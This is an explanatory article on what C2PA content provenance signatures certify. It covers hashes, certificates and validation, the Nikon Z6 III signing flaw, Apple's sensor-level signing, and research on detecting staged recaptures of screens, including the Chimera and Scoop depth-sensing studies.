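# What content provenance standards cannot certify about staged but authentic recordings

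## What does a valid signature on a recording establish?

Content provenance standards are technical rules for recording, in a checkable form, which device or program made a digital file, when, and what people did to it afterwards. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body under the Linux Foundation, publishes the best-known open standard. A camera, phone, editing program or AI image generator that follows the standard attaches a signed record to the files it produces. Engineers call this record a manifest, and its public name is a Content Credential. Software called a validator later reads the record and reports whether it still matches the file.

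The standard covers photographs, video, live streams, sound and documents. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out its rules, and version 2.3 dates from December 2025. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives 2.4 as the current version. It reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme by 14 May 2026, and that more than 120 other companies were interested. Much of this interest comes from the spread of AI tools that produce photorealistic images. If an honest file carries a good record of its origin, nobody has to search its pixels for signs of forgery.

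How much a valid signature helps depends on what a viewer wants to know. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a burnt-out car with a camera that signs its photographs. An electrical fault started the fire, but a week later a stranger posts the untouched file with a caption that describes an attack. A validator correctly reports that the file has not changed since a genuine camera signed it, even though the caption is false.

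### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a number of fixed length. SHA-256, which C2PA permits along with two longer variants, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, while a file that differs by a single bit gives a hash that looks unrelated. SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, and if that holds, a short hash can stand in for a large photograph. A hash alone offers little protection, because a forger who alters the picture can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

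A digital signature relies on two linked numbers that the signer generates, a private key that stays secret and a public key for everyone else. One calculation combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. Another uses the public key, the message and the signature to check whether the signature is valid. A valid signature means that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show whether the message is true, because the calculation treats the message as a string of bits.

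A public key is a number that doesn't show whose it is. A certificate is a short document, signed by a certificate authority, that ties a public key to a named holder for a stated period. C2PA (2025) prefers established technology, so it uses X.509 certificates, the same kind that browsers rely on for secure websites. But anyone with free software can make a certificate in the name of a famous camera maker and sign it themselves. A validator therefore needs a trust list, a set of authorities whose certificates it accepts. It starts with the camera's certificate and traces the chain of signing authorities until it reaches one on the list or the chain ends. An authority can also revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance after a thief has copied the private key.

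In the example, the certificate identifies the signer as the camera or its maker, not the photographer. Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, released in January 2024, introduced a default trust list for authorities that certify hardware and software, and removed identified people from the metadata that accompanies assertions. C2PA's conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, assesses products against published security requirements, but vendors outside it may still declare for themselves that they follow the specification. A camera's signature therefore rests on an engineering judgement about a product. Nobody in this chain has vouched for the photographer or visited the side street.

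### From the shutter to the validator

When the photographer presses the shutter, the sensor turns light into numbers. Each point on a typical sensor records only one colour, so the camera's processor fills in the missing colours (a step called demosaicing). It then corrects for the lens and compresses the result into a JPEG file. The camera then builds the manifest.

A C2PA manifest begins with assertions, which are single statements about the file. In the specification's example of a photograph, these include details of the camera, a thumbnail and the hashes that bind the picture to the manifest. Another assertion lists actions, such as the creation of the file. The binding matters most for security. The camera hashes the bytes of the file, leaving out those where the manifest will sit, because the manifest cannot contain a hash that covers the manifest itself. C2PA calls this a hard binding.

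The camera next lists all the assertions, each with its own hash. The specification calls this list a "claim", though the word keeps its everyday meaning elsewhere in this subject. The list separates "created" assertions, which C2PA attributes to the signer, from "gathered" assertions, which come from elsewhere and which the signer does not vouch for. Text that a person types in belongs in the gathered part, so a signed record can include a photographer's caption without the camera maker's backing.

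Finally, the camera signs the list with its private key, adds its certificate and embeds the manifest in the JPEG. Where it can, the camera also obtains a time-stamp from an independent authority, which proves that the signature existed at that time, and a statement from the certificate authority that the certificate is in good standing.

The steps lock together. Write P for the protected bytes of the picture, B for the binding assertion, L for the list and H for the hash function. Then

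- B contains H(P),
- L contains H(B),
- the signature is Sign(private key, L).

If a forger changes one pixel, H(P) no longer matches B. If the forger rewrites B to match, H(B) no longer matches L. If the forger also replaces L, the new L fails the signature check under the camera's public key. To pass every check, the forger needs the private key or a way to get the false picture into the camera before it signs.

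On the other side, a validator opens the file, takes the last manifest in it as the active one and looks for exactly one list. C2PA divides the rest of the work into six phases and prescribes no order for them:

1. Signature. The validator follows the certificate chain to its trust list and checks the signature on L with the public key from the certificate.
2. Time-stamp. If there is one, it has to match this signature and come from an authority on a separate list, and the time in it has to fall within the certificate's period of validity. Without a usable time-stamp, the certificate must be valid on the day of the check, so that an unstamped record lapses when the certificate expires.
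3. Revocation. The validator reads any statement about the certificate that the camera stored in the file. It may also ask the certificate authority online, but C2PA makes this query optional, because an observer could learn from it which file somebody is examining.
4. Assertions. The validator recomputes the hash of every assertion and compares it with the entry in L. It rejects the record if it finds an assertion that L does not mention, or if there is more or less than one hard binding.
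5. Ingredients. These are earlier files that went into this one. A photograph fresh from the camera has none.
6. Content. The validator recomputes H(P) from the file in hand and compares it with B.

The fifth phase applies when a newspaper crops the picture of the car. An editing program that follows the standard opens the signed photograph, validates it, records the result and signs a new manifest, which lists the photograph as an ingredient and includes the camera's manifest. Editors may remove certain assertions, for example to protect a source, but the new manifest must declare the removal. They may not remove the hard binding or the list of actions.

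C2PA reduces all this to a few results for the public. "Valid" means that the record and the file are intact, though the signer may not be on C2PA's trust list. "Trusted" means that they are intact and the signer is on the list. The remaining result, that the validator found no credentials, is hard to interpret. The picture may come from a device that never signs, or somebody may have taken a screenshot, which does not keep the record. A watermark hidden in the pixels can sometimes lead back to a lost record. Otherwise, a validator cannot distinguish an honest photograph from a forgery when neither has credentials.

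Each of the six phases compares one piece of data with another, such as a hash with a hash, a certificate with a list, or a time with an interval. The procedure uses the picture only as bytes to hash, so a validator would run the same steps and get the same result whatever the photograph showed.

### What C2PA means by authenticity

The C2PA specification defines authenticity as a property of digital content comprising a set of facts that can be "cryptographically verified as not having been tampered with". A file is authentic in this sense if its record and content remain as the signer left them. The everyday meaning is much broader, and requires an authentic photograph of an attack to show a real attack.

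C2PA deliberately limits what a valid signature establishes. Under its guiding principles, specifications should not offer "value judgments" on whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", but should provide a way to check that assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. The specification's trust model likewise covers the signer's identity and leaves consumers to weigh that identity with other signals and decide whether the assertions are true.

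There is a good argument for not certifying truth. A standards body that did so would need investigators wherever recordings are made, and its verdicts would reflect the politics of whoever employed them. Still, the specification opens by describing a wider problem, that "mis-attributed and mis-contextualized content spreads quickly" on social platforms, and the photograph of the car is an example that passes every check.

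Posting that photograph involves five separate claims, and a viewer who sees a verification mark could think it covers any of them.

| Claim | What it means for the photograph of the car | Does a sound signature support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The protected data has not changed since the camera signed it. | Yes. |
| Capture | The data came from the sensor of a genuine camera. | Yes, as far as the camera's design keeps other data away from the signing step. |
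| Scene | A real car stood in front of the lens, and not a screen or print that showed one. | No. |
| Event | The car burned where it stands, and nobody arranged the wreck to mislead. | No. |
| Caption | The fire was an attack, at the place and time given. | No, though a signed time or place may contradict the caption. |

The last three claims can fail in different ways. If somebody photographed an AI-made picture of a car on a monitor, the scene claim is false. If an activist had a wreck towed to the street and scattered bullet casings around it, the scene is real but the event claim is false. In the original story, the photographer saw a real car that had burned there, and only the caption is wrong.

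A small calculation shows what the signature does to a viewer's beliefs. Say that a viewer, before checking, gives a 40 per cent chance that the picture is AI-generated, 30 per cent that it shows an attack and 30 per cent that it shows an accident. A sound capture signature removes the first possibility, setting aside pictures of screens. The other two rise to 50 per cent each. The odds between them stay at one to one, because the camera would have signed the same wreck whatever caused the fire:

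odds after = odds before × P(signature | attack) ÷ P(signature | accident) = 1 × 1.

The signature gives the viewer good reason to raise their belief in an attack from 30 to 50 per cent, and equally good reason to raise their belief in an accident. It settles the matter for someone who only doubted whether a machine made the picture, but it doesn't help someone choose between two explanations of a real wreck. The ratio could even fall below one if people who wanted to pass off accidents as attacks deliberately used cameras that sign.

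### A camera's entry for "real life"

One standard assertion seems to cover more than the table allows. The actions in a manifest can include a field for the type of source, whose values come from a vocabulary maintained by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The value for an ordinary digital photograph is "digitalCapture". IPTC's *Digital capture sampled from real life* defines it as media "captured from a real-life source" with a digital camera or recording device. The entry dates from 2008, and the IPTC last modified it in September 2024. A related value, "computationalCapture", covers the automatic merging of several frames, which phones commonly do. Its definition also refers to a real-life source (IPTC, 2024).

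The definition makes two claims. The first is a capture claim, that the file came from a digital camera. A camera maker can stand behind this claim because it built the route from the sensor to the signing key. The second is a scene claim, that the source was real life. An ordinary camera takes no measurement that would settle this, because its sensor measures light, and light from a monitor arrives through the same lens as light from a street. Firmware that writes "digitalCapture" does so because the picture came in through the shutter, so it would write the same value for a photograph of a screen, a trick known as recapture.

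The validator confirms only that the assertion is well-formed and unaltered. If the camera listed it as a created assertion, C2PA also attributes it to the signer. The words "real life" can therefore pass from a vocabulary into a signed manifest, and then to a viewer, without any person or instrument having checked whether they are true of the recording.

### Where the signing happens

A valid signature supports the claim that a device captured the recording, but that claim is only as reliable as the security of the path between the sensor and the private key. Designs differ in how much of that path is exposed to tampering before signing.

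At the weak end, a program on a computer or server holds the key and signs the file it receives. C2PA's guiding principles allow signing on a device or on a server, and recommend that the record state which was used. Software signing suits an AI company labelling its own output, or a newspaper recording that it cropped an image. For a photograph, it supports the integrity claim from the moment of signing, but the capture claim depends on the honesty of whoever supplied the file.

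Many cameras sign images inside the device, but only at the end of the processing pipeline. This is convenient because the signature covers the finished image that people will see, but anything that enters the pipeline earlier is signed too. Apple (2026), in announcing its own rival scheme, says an attacker can feed false pixel data into the connection between the sensor and the processor, or take over the operating system and change the image before signing.

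In September 2025, Nikon owner Adam Horshack found a third way that needed no special equipment. Nikon's Z6 III could sign photographs under the C2PA standard, and it had a multiple-exposure mode that merges several pictures into one. The heise online article *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes how Horshack copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA support onto the Z6 III's memory card and had the Z6 III merge it with a black frame. The Z6 III signed the result as its own. Horshack did not have to break any cryptography, since the hash was correct and the private key never left the camera. The method worked because the camera's design let a stored file take the place of light from the lens.

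Horshack then used an AI generator to make a picture of a pug at the controls of an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format and put the data into the structure of a real raw file from a second Z6 III. The signing camera accepted that file too, and the picture validated, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Of the five claims, integrity was true, because nobody had changed the file after signing, but capture was false, because the picture never came from the sensor of the genuine camera that signed it.

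Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon suspended its authenticity service and confirmed that it would revoke every C2PA certificate issued up to then. Heise online's *Photo news* notes that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images, and it agrees with PetaPixel that Nikon could not solve the problem alone.

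Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification allows a signature to pass validation after its certificate has been revoked in two cases. First, if the file contains no usable statement of the certificate's revocation status, a validator may skip the online query and log a notice instead of a failure. Second, if a trusted time-stamp places the signature before the revocation, the specification counts the certificate as good at the time of signing. In security notes written for an earlier version, C2PA presents this durability as a benefit, because a photographer's archive should not become worthless when a certificate lapses. But when a flawed camera has been used to make forgeries, its maker has to date the revocation before the first forgery, which also invalidates every honest photograph signed with that certificate since then.

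### Signing in the sensor

Apple announced Apple Reference Image on 15 September 2026 to address these weaknesses. This optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max works only with the main camera. It moves the first signature to the sensor, the earliest possible point.

Software must demosaic and correct a sensor's raw values to produce a viewable picture, but any such change breaks a signature on those values. Apple therefore splits the work into two phases, modeled on film photography.

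In the first phase, the phone makes a secure digital negative. The sensor restarts through a protected boot sequence into a special capture mode, where it signs the pixel data immediately after capture and its own firmware cannot modify the data. If someone feeds in false pixels on the way to the processor, or the phone's owner breaks into the operating system to change them, the data will no longer match the sensor's signature. The same signature covers facts the sensor produces about the capture. A separate security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs a few values from elsewhere in the phone, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom. These values cannot alter the pixels. The negative also includes two timestamps, one from before the capture and one from after.

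In the second phase, Private Cloud Compute develops the negative into a picture. These are Apple's servers for processing personal data that its own staff cannot see. A compromised phone cannot affect this processing, and Apple requires that the steps from raw pixels to finished image be publicly verifiable. 9to5Mac, which found traces of the feature in a test version of iOS 27 before the launch, also described a design that keeps the raw photo from Apple. The finished reference image carries Apple's signature. Apple also promises that no outside observer can tell whether two reference images came from the same phone, so viewers cannot be shown a key that belongs to one device. Apple can revoke fraudulent images without exposing the photographer.

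Judged against the Nikon case, the design is a clear advance, because the process begins with the sensor's own signature and a file on a memory card cannot enter it. But it depends on one company, which designs the sensor, runs the servers and signs the result. It also needs that particular sensor, so a software update cannot bring it to older phones. Apple faults the C2PA approach for attaching provenance only after capture. Some of that criticism concerns how makers have built their cameras more than what the standard permits, since C2PA's principles let each maker decide where in its system to sign.

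Apple uses "semantic authenticity" to mean that a reference image "must faithfully show what the sensor captured". This requirement concerns fidelity between sensor and picture, though the word "semantic" suggests meaning. It is a strong form of the capture claim, with an added assurance that processing has not changed what the picture shows. Apple starts its announcement with photographs used to prove that something really happened, which is an event claim, but ends by guaranteeing a real photograph from a real iPhone sensor at a specific time. An iPhone 18 Pro pointed at the burnt-out car would produce a reference image that fully meets the requirement, and the stranger could post that image with the same caption.

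### Forged records and misleading pictures

The pug and the car are both deceptive despite their valid signatures, but they need different remedies. In Nikon's case, the record was false because it presented a picture as the camera's own capture when no camera had taken it. Engineers can find such a fault, fix it in firmware, revoke the certificates and press validator operators to honour the revocation. Sensor signing prevents a whole class of these attacks.

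In the car example, the camera took the picture, and every entry in the manifest may be accurate. Revoking the certificate would withdraw backing from a camera that worked as its maker promised. The false claim is in a caption that a stranger typed into a social media post. The signature doesn't cover that caption because it is outside the file. If the stranger had used an editing program to add it to the manifest, it would have belonged among the gathered assertions, and the validator would have confirmed only that nobody had changed the wording since.

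*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short paper drawn from a longer technical study of the C2PA specifications, calls C2PA a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Nikon's experience supports that caution, though better engineering may eventually resolve the concerns. A court would then have firm grounds to believe that a particular kind of camera took the picture of the car. It would still need other evidence, such as a fire investigator's report, to determine what caused the fire.

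## Can a camera tell a real scene from a picture of one?

An ordinary camera cannot distinguish a real scene from a picture of one. Suppose a forger generates a picture of a burning car with AI, shows it full-screen on a good television and photographs the screen with a camera that signs its pictures. The camera signs this photograph as it would any other, and a validator reports the record as trusted. The integrity and capture claims are true, but the scene claim is false because no car was in front of the lens.

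Signing closer to the sensor, as Apple's design does, doesn't help a camera tell a real scene from a picture of one. Nikon's fault let a stored file bypass the lens, and better firmware can close that route. But a picture on a television enters through the lens as light, just as a real scene does, so firmware can't block it. To support the claim that the scene was real, either the device has to record something about its surroundings that a picture of them would lack, or someone has to find traces of the screen in the finished photograph.

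### Kinds of recapture

*Scoop*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Farrukh and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, and Microsoft, defines a recapture as a photograph or video taken wholly or partly from a display medium. The medium may be a screen, a projection or a print, and it may be flat, curved or specially shaped, like a 3D-printed model.

In a full recapture, a photographed screen or print, such as a television, fills the whole frame. A partial recapture mixes real and displayed things. A person might stand in front of a large screen showing a famous square and seem to have travelled there. Or a forger might put a life-size cardboard cutout of a celebrity in a real room and photograph it with a camera that also records the location, so that the celebrity seems, from the signed file, to have been there.

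Many recaptures fool nobody because the edge of the television, for example, is in the picture. Liu and colleagues call a recapture misleading when viewers cannot identify the medium, and malicious when somebody has also crafted the displayed content to deceive them. If a football fan photographs a match on a big television with no frame in view, friends may think the fan was in the stadium. That picture is misleading but not malicious. This distinction limits what any detector can do, because a device might be able to establish that a flat screen was in front of it but cannot determine the photographer's intentions.

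One important case does not fit the definitions well. Someone could display an unaltered photograph from an old war and take a new photograph of it today. The new file would carry a valid signature and today's date, which is correct for the second photograph but years too late for the scene.

Recapture is much older than signing cameras. People used to fool face-recognition systems by holding up printed photographs, and later used phones and tablets once screens were good enough. Makers of those systems responded with depth sensors and with tests that require the user to perform a randomly chosen action. These defences work because the system is designed to look at a face and can give the user instructions. A news photograph can show anything, and viewers see it long after the event, when it is too late to give instructions.

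Until recently, as Liu and colleagues point out, a forger had little reason to photograph a fake to fool human viewers, because it was simpler to post the fake file itself. Signing gives forgers a reason, because photographing the fake adds the camera signature that the file lacks. Someone has to set up a screen and a camera for each picture, while software can produce purely digital fakes by the thousand. The extra work should discourage mass production, but it will hardly deter someone who needs a single convincing photograph for an insurance claim or the eve of an election.

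### Can people see the difference?

Liu and colleagues digitally erased a wallet from a photograph, showed the altered picture on a television and photographed the screen with a phone. The result looked like an ordinary photograph of a place where no wallet had been.

To find out whether people notice, the researchers showed 43 adults recruited at their own university 16 photographs each, in random order on a 14-inch laptop. Eight were originals and eight were full recaptures from large, high-quality televisions. After the survey explained the two kinds, participants labelled each photograph as original or recaptured. They were right 50.15 per cent of the time on average (95 per cent confidence interval 45.88 to 54.42), compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The group may have had a very slight ability to tell the pictures apart, but not a useful one. Most participants said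 they had no confidence in their answers.

The paper also breaks the result down, with a slip. It gives a true-positive rate of 44.19 per cent (recaptures that people recognised) and a false-positive rate of 56.1 per cent (originals that they took for recaptures). With equal numbers of each kind, those figures would make the overall accuracy about 44 per cent. The reported accuracy only comes out if 56.1 per cent is the share of originals that people labelled correctly:

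(44.19 + 56.1) ÷ 2 ≈ 50.15.

The actual false-positive rate was therefore about 43.9 per cent, and people correctly identified recaptures at about the same rate.

The participants averaged 24 years old and all came from one institution, so they do not represent the public. But they knew the test was about half-hidden screens, unlike somebody scrolling through a news feed. The study covered only televisions. Liu and colleagues expect good projectors and cardboard cutouts to pass as well, but did not test this on people. A forensic examiner who can enlarge the original file has more information than a participant looking at a laptop, and most research on recapture has tried to automate the examiner's work.

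### Traces of the screen

A screen's pixels and a camera sensor's light detectors are both arranged in grids. When a camera photographs a screen, the two grids can interfere and produce moiré patterns, the wavy or coloured bands often seen in pictures of computer monitors.

The cause is a limit on sampling. A sensor whose pixels lie a distance Δx apart needs at least two samples for each repetition of a pattern, so it can only record patterns faithfully up to a frequency of

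f = 1 ÷ (2Δx),

which engineers call the Nyquist frequency. With distance measured in sensor pixels, the limit is 0.5 repetitions per pixel. Suppose that the image of the screen's grid, as it falls on the sensor, repeats 0.9 times per pixel. That is too fine for the sensor, and the samples come out the same as they would for a pattern that repeats 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 times per pixel. The photograph then shows bands ten pixels apart which were on neither the screen nor the original picture. Most sensors also measure green at more points than red or blue, so the colours go wrong in different ways and the bands can take on false tints.

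A detector can look for these bands, often after splitting the image into coarse and fine detail. Other detectors rely on texture, colour shifts, edge sharpness or the fine detail that an image loses when it is photographed again. For prints, some look for the surface structure of the paper. Such methods do well on the data their designers used, and *Chimera* (Park, Vilesov and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy.

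But these traces don't generalize well from one screen to another. The moiré pattern depends on the pixel spacing of the screen and the sensor, and on the distance and angle between them. A model trained on one set of screens and cameras learns the traces of that equipment, and manufacturers keep releasing new panels. Liu and colleagues note that most existing detectors depend on prior knowledge of the medium and the camera, and that the attacker chooses both.

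### Chimera

Park and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether a determined forger could evade such detectors. They assumed the picture would be signed, since a genuine camera signs whatever it photographs, and asked whether software could still detect the forgery. A recapture detector may find traces of the screen, and an AI-image detector may find traces of the generator that made the displayed picture, so the forger succeeds only if both miss.

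The researchers used three recapture detectors and two AI-image detectors. The main test pictures were real photographs and AI-generated images of cats, churches and horses. The researchers photographed these pictures on a MacBook screen with an iPhone 12 and on an LG monitor with an industrial camera. They then compared ordinary recaptures with recaptures of pictures they had prepared for the particular camera and screen.

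The recapture detectors recognised between 81 and 96 per cent of the ordinary recaptures of AI images from the MacBook, but only between 5 and 47 per cent of the specially prepared ones. The detector that looks for moiré did worst, dropping from 81 to 4.5 per cent. Even without the attack, the detectors wrongly labelled between 8 and 17 per cent of real, unrecaptured photographs as recaptures, which would be a problem for a newsroom.

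The AI-image detectors lost less accuracy, and most of the loss came from recapture itself rather than the special preparation. FatFormer, the better of the two, averaged 98 per cent on the original files. Photographing unprepared pictures off a screen cut this to 74 per cent on the MacBook and 77 per cent on the monitor, and preparing the pictures first cut it further, to 70 and 69 per cent. The weaker detector averaged only 71 per cent on the original files, and on the MacBook it did slightly better against the prepared pictures than against ordinary recaptures. The paper's summary reports that the attack reduced the accuracy of both kinds of detector by more than 50 per cent, but its detailed results support that only for the recapture detectors.

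An AI-image detector looks for faint patterns that a generator leaves in the pixels. Photographing a fake on a screen overlays the screen's patterns on them and loses some fine detail. The new photograph therefore gives the fake a provenance signature while damaging the evidence that might have exposed it.

The best AI-image detector and one of the recapture detectors together let through less than 1 per cent of ordinary recaptures of AI images. In the forger's best case, about 14 per cent of the prepared pictures passed both. Stopping the rest would still be useful against a flood of careless fakes, but it is less reassuring against a careful forger, who needs only one picture to get through and can make more.

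Park and colleagues also found that the detectors generalised poorly. In a further test with 2,000 AI-generated faces, on the same MacBook and iPhone, one version of the moiré detector recognised only 41 per cent of recaptures of unprepared pictures. When the researchers retrained a recapture detector on examples of their own attack, it learned to catch prepared pictures from that screen but failed on pictures from another one.

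The forger faces limits too. The attack has to be tailored to one camera and one screen in a fixed position, it needs hundreds of practice recaptures, and some of the results looked poor. Park and colleagues suggest that a camera system could check for an abnormal number of recaptures, though they expect better training methods to make that defence obsolete. They have more confidence in cameras that measure depth with a second lens or a laser sensor, which could detect that the supposed street is flat.

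### Measuring depth

Scoop, the system that Liu and colleagues built, follows that approach. It uses a time-of-flight sensor, a component that several phones already have for focusing and for augmented reality. The sensor emits light, usually infrared, and measures how long the reflection takes to return. If the delay is t and the speed of light is c, the distance is

d = c × t ÷ 2,

with the division by two because the light travels there and back. For a wall two metres away, t is about 13 billionths of a second. A direct time-of-flight sensor, like the one in the iPhone 14 Pro, times this delay itself. An indirect sensor, like the one in Samsung's Galaxy S20 Plus, emits light that pulses regularly and works out the delay from the shift in the rhythm of the reflection. Stray reflections confuse the indirect kind more easily.

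In a recapture, the photographed surface is flat but the picture on it appears to have depth. Scoop has to check for both, because rejecting every picture of something flat would also reject genuine pictures of walls, floors and tabletops. It measures apparent depth with an AI model that estimates distances from a single ordinary photograph.

Depth-estimation models make much the same mistake with recaptures as people do. Liu and colleagues displayed a photograph of a real scene on a television and photographed the set twice, once with its frame visible and once without. The models treated the picture as a flat surface when the frame was visible. Without it, every model they tried estimated the depths of the displayed scene, as if the camera had been there. Scoop uses this error by comparing the model's estimate, which represents what a viewer would be led to believe, with what the sensor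 measured.

The procedure has five steps:

1. At capture, the phone records the picture and a depth map, which holds a measured distance for each point. The depth map becomes part of the signed provenance record, so a forger cannot swap it later.
2. When somebody opens the file in a compatible viewer, the AI model estimates a second depth map from the picture alone.
3. The viewer software turns both maps into clouds of points in space, removes noise and divides the measured cloud into continuous surfaces, such as a wall, a table or a television.
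4. For each measured surface, the software takes the matching pixels in the estimated cloud and checks whether the two agree.
5. If they do not agree, it marks that part of the picture in red.

In the fourth step, Scoop compares the shapes in the two maps instead of subtracting one map from the other, which would produce differences everywhere. The AI model's map is fine-grained but unreliable about absolute distances, particularly between one object and another, while the sensor's map is accurate but coarse. Scoop applies three tests, each more tolerant than the last, and flags a surface only if it fails all of them. The first checks whether the estimated points also form one continuous surface. If they do not, the second checks whether the largest piece covers most of the area, for instance 90 per cent. If that fails too, the third shifts and rotates one set of points to match the other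 and checks the quality of the fit.

When the camera films the forger's television, the sensor measures a single flat surface two metres away. From the picture, the AI model estimates a car in the foreground, a pavement beside it and houses well behind. The estimated points break up into several pieces, none of which covers nearly the whole area, and no rotation turns a street into a flat panel, so the whole picture turns red. With a real white wall, both maps show one flat surface and the picture passes. In a partial recapture, only the cutout or the screen should turn red.

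Liu and colleagues present the red area as a prompt for viewers to look more closely and decide for themselves. They have not yet tested whether people understand the marking.

### How reliable are the warnings?

No suitable collection of pictures with depth data existed, so Liu and colleagues made one. It has 122 distinct cases, 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes, each recorded as a photograph and a ten-second video on both phones. The recaptured pictures were shown on three large televisions, with a projector, or as life-size cardboard cutouts. The scenes varied in background, subject and lighting. The developers tuned the system on separate material.

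| Phone and depth map | Recaptures that Scoop flagged | Ordinary scenes that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro, 768 × 432 points | 94.81% | 0.02% as printed, probably about 2% |
| iPhone 14 Pro, reduced to 320 × 180 points | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Galaxy S20 Plus, 310 × 205 points | 74.03% | 17.78% |

The figure of 0.02 per cent cannot be right, because with 44 ordinary scenes the lowest possible rate above zero is one false alarm, or 2.3 per cent. The figure is most likely the fraction 0.02 with a percentage sign added by mistake. The other figures in the table fit whole numbers if there were 77 recaptures and 45 ordinary scenes, a slightly different split from the stated one. Then 73 of 77 is 94.81 per cent, 57 of 77 is 74.03 per cent, and 8 of 45 is 17.78 per cent. One false alarm in 45 is 2.2 per cent, or 0.02 as a rounded fraction.

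If 10 of 1,000 signed photographs were misleading recaptures, the iPhone at full resolution would catch nine or ten of them. At a false-positive rate of 2.2 per cent, it would also flag about 22 honest photographs, so roughly 30 per cent of its warnings would be correct. At a rate of 0.02 per cent, it would almost never raise a false alarm, and 98 per cent of its warnings would be correct. The Samsung phone would give about seven correct warnings and some 176 false ones, so an editor would soon stop reading its warnings.

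The middle row of the table helps explain the gap between the phones. When the iPhone's depth map was reduced to about the Samsung's resolution, its false alarms rose to the Samsung's rate, but it still caught far more recaptures. Coarse depth maps thus seem to cause the false alarms, mostly in scenes full of flat surfaces. The missed recaptures have more to do with the Samsung's indirect sensor and how precisely its view lines up with the main camera's. Apple aligns the iPhone's depth sensor and main camera at the factory, while the researchers had to align the Samsung's by hand. The Samsung struggled most with reflective screens and with scenes that mixed real objects and displays.

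On the 16 photographs from the user study, the iPhone version caught all eight recaptures and wrongly flagged one original. The Samsung version caught seven and also flagged one original. Both did far better than the 43 people.

Better depth data takes more storage, computing time and energy. At full resolution on the iPhone, the depth map added 648 kilobytes to each photograph, about 27 per cent of its size, and the comparison took 69 seconds on average on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. At the lower resolution it took about three seconds, but that setting produced the false alarms. On the Samsung, recording depth raised the energy needed to take a photograph by 56 per cent. A server could run the comparison once and attach the result to the file, so viewers wouldn't have to wait, but they would have to trust another party.

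Liu and colleagues allow edits to remove depth data but never to add it. If an editor crops a photograph, the software must crop the depth map to match, and if an editor blurs a face to protect a witness, the software deletes the depth data under it. If an editor pastes an object into the picture, that area has no depth data, which the viewer software can detect.

### What depth does not catch

The sensors in these phones reach about eight metres, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that Scoop works beyond that. They consider this range enough for most indoor recaptures, because a screen that fills the frame from further away would be very large and expensive. But a lot of news happens more than eight metres from the camera. For a photograph of a burning car across a wide street, the depth map may contain the kerb and little else, so a viewer can't use the comparison to check the car. Longer-range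 sensors exist, including one for professional drones that the paper says reaches 450 metres.

Three-dimensional props are another gap. Scoop checks for a conflict between measured and apparent depth, and a full-size model of a head has the same measured depth as a real one. Liu and colleagues expect miniatures to fail the check because the sizes would not match, but they ran no tests on three-dimensional props and claim no protection against them. They also did not test curved screens.

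Depth measurements cannot distinguish a flat subject from a picture of one. If someone alters a signed contract on a computer, displays it on a monitor and photographs it, the sensor measures a flat surface and the AI model estimates one, so no warning appears. This matters because people often use photographs of documents as proof of a payment, a qualification or a promise. A reader would do better to check with the document's issuer.

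Liu and colleagues obtained the 94.81 per cent figure on ordinary recaptures, and nobody in their study tried to defeat Scoop in the way that Park and colleagues tried to defeat the image detectors. A forger cannot alter the measured depth without attacking the hardware, but can choose the picture from which an AI model estimates the apparent depth. Depth is still a more reliable signal than moiré, since a flat panel stays flat whichever company made it.

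### Sony's check, and Apple's silence

Sony already sells a depth check for some of its cameras. The company says its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can verify that a camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. Sony says this is necessary because a digital signature alone cannot distinguish a solid subject from a picture on a high-definition monitor.

Sony says the cameras record the picture and the depth data along a single light axis. This avoids the problem Liu and colleagues had with the Samsung phone, whose depth sensor captures the scene from a slightly different position than its camera. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* links the data to the autofocus system, which on several of Sony's expensive models can already display a map of what is in focus. The usual kind of autofocus compares light entering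 through opposite sides of the lens, and the difference between the two views depends on distance. The two sides are at most a few centimetres apart, so these measurements become less precise as the subject moves away. If Sony's depth data comes from autofocus, the check should work best on people and objects fairly near the camera.

Sony's check, as the company describes it, looks for positive evidence of a solid subject, whereas Scoop looks for a contradiction and does not flag a flat subject with no apparent depth. An honest photograph of a painting or a letter could hardly provide evidence of a solid subject, so a missing 3D result does not imply forgery. Sony describes the check as highly accurate, but comparing it with Scoop would require detection and false-alarm rates for both systems on the same recaptures.

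The depth check is Sony's own addition on top of the C2PA standard and runs on Sony's verification service, so someone who opens a Sony photograph in a general C2PA validator gets the usual hash and certificate results. Sony extended the service for news organisations to video in October 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025). As of December 2026, the version for individual photographers covered only still images. Its signing licence costs $24.99 a year. A limited number of verification reports are free each month, and a paid plan provides more. Sony states in a footnote that a report does not show whether the claims accompanying a photograph are true.

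Apple has not said whether Reference Image checks for screens. Its published aim is that the authenticated image should correspond to the scene that was "actually photographed", but that scene could be a television. Developers raised this objection soon after the launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sam Gregory of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, writes in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that Apple's technical paper leaves open whether the feature checks for screens. Apple briefed him before the launch.

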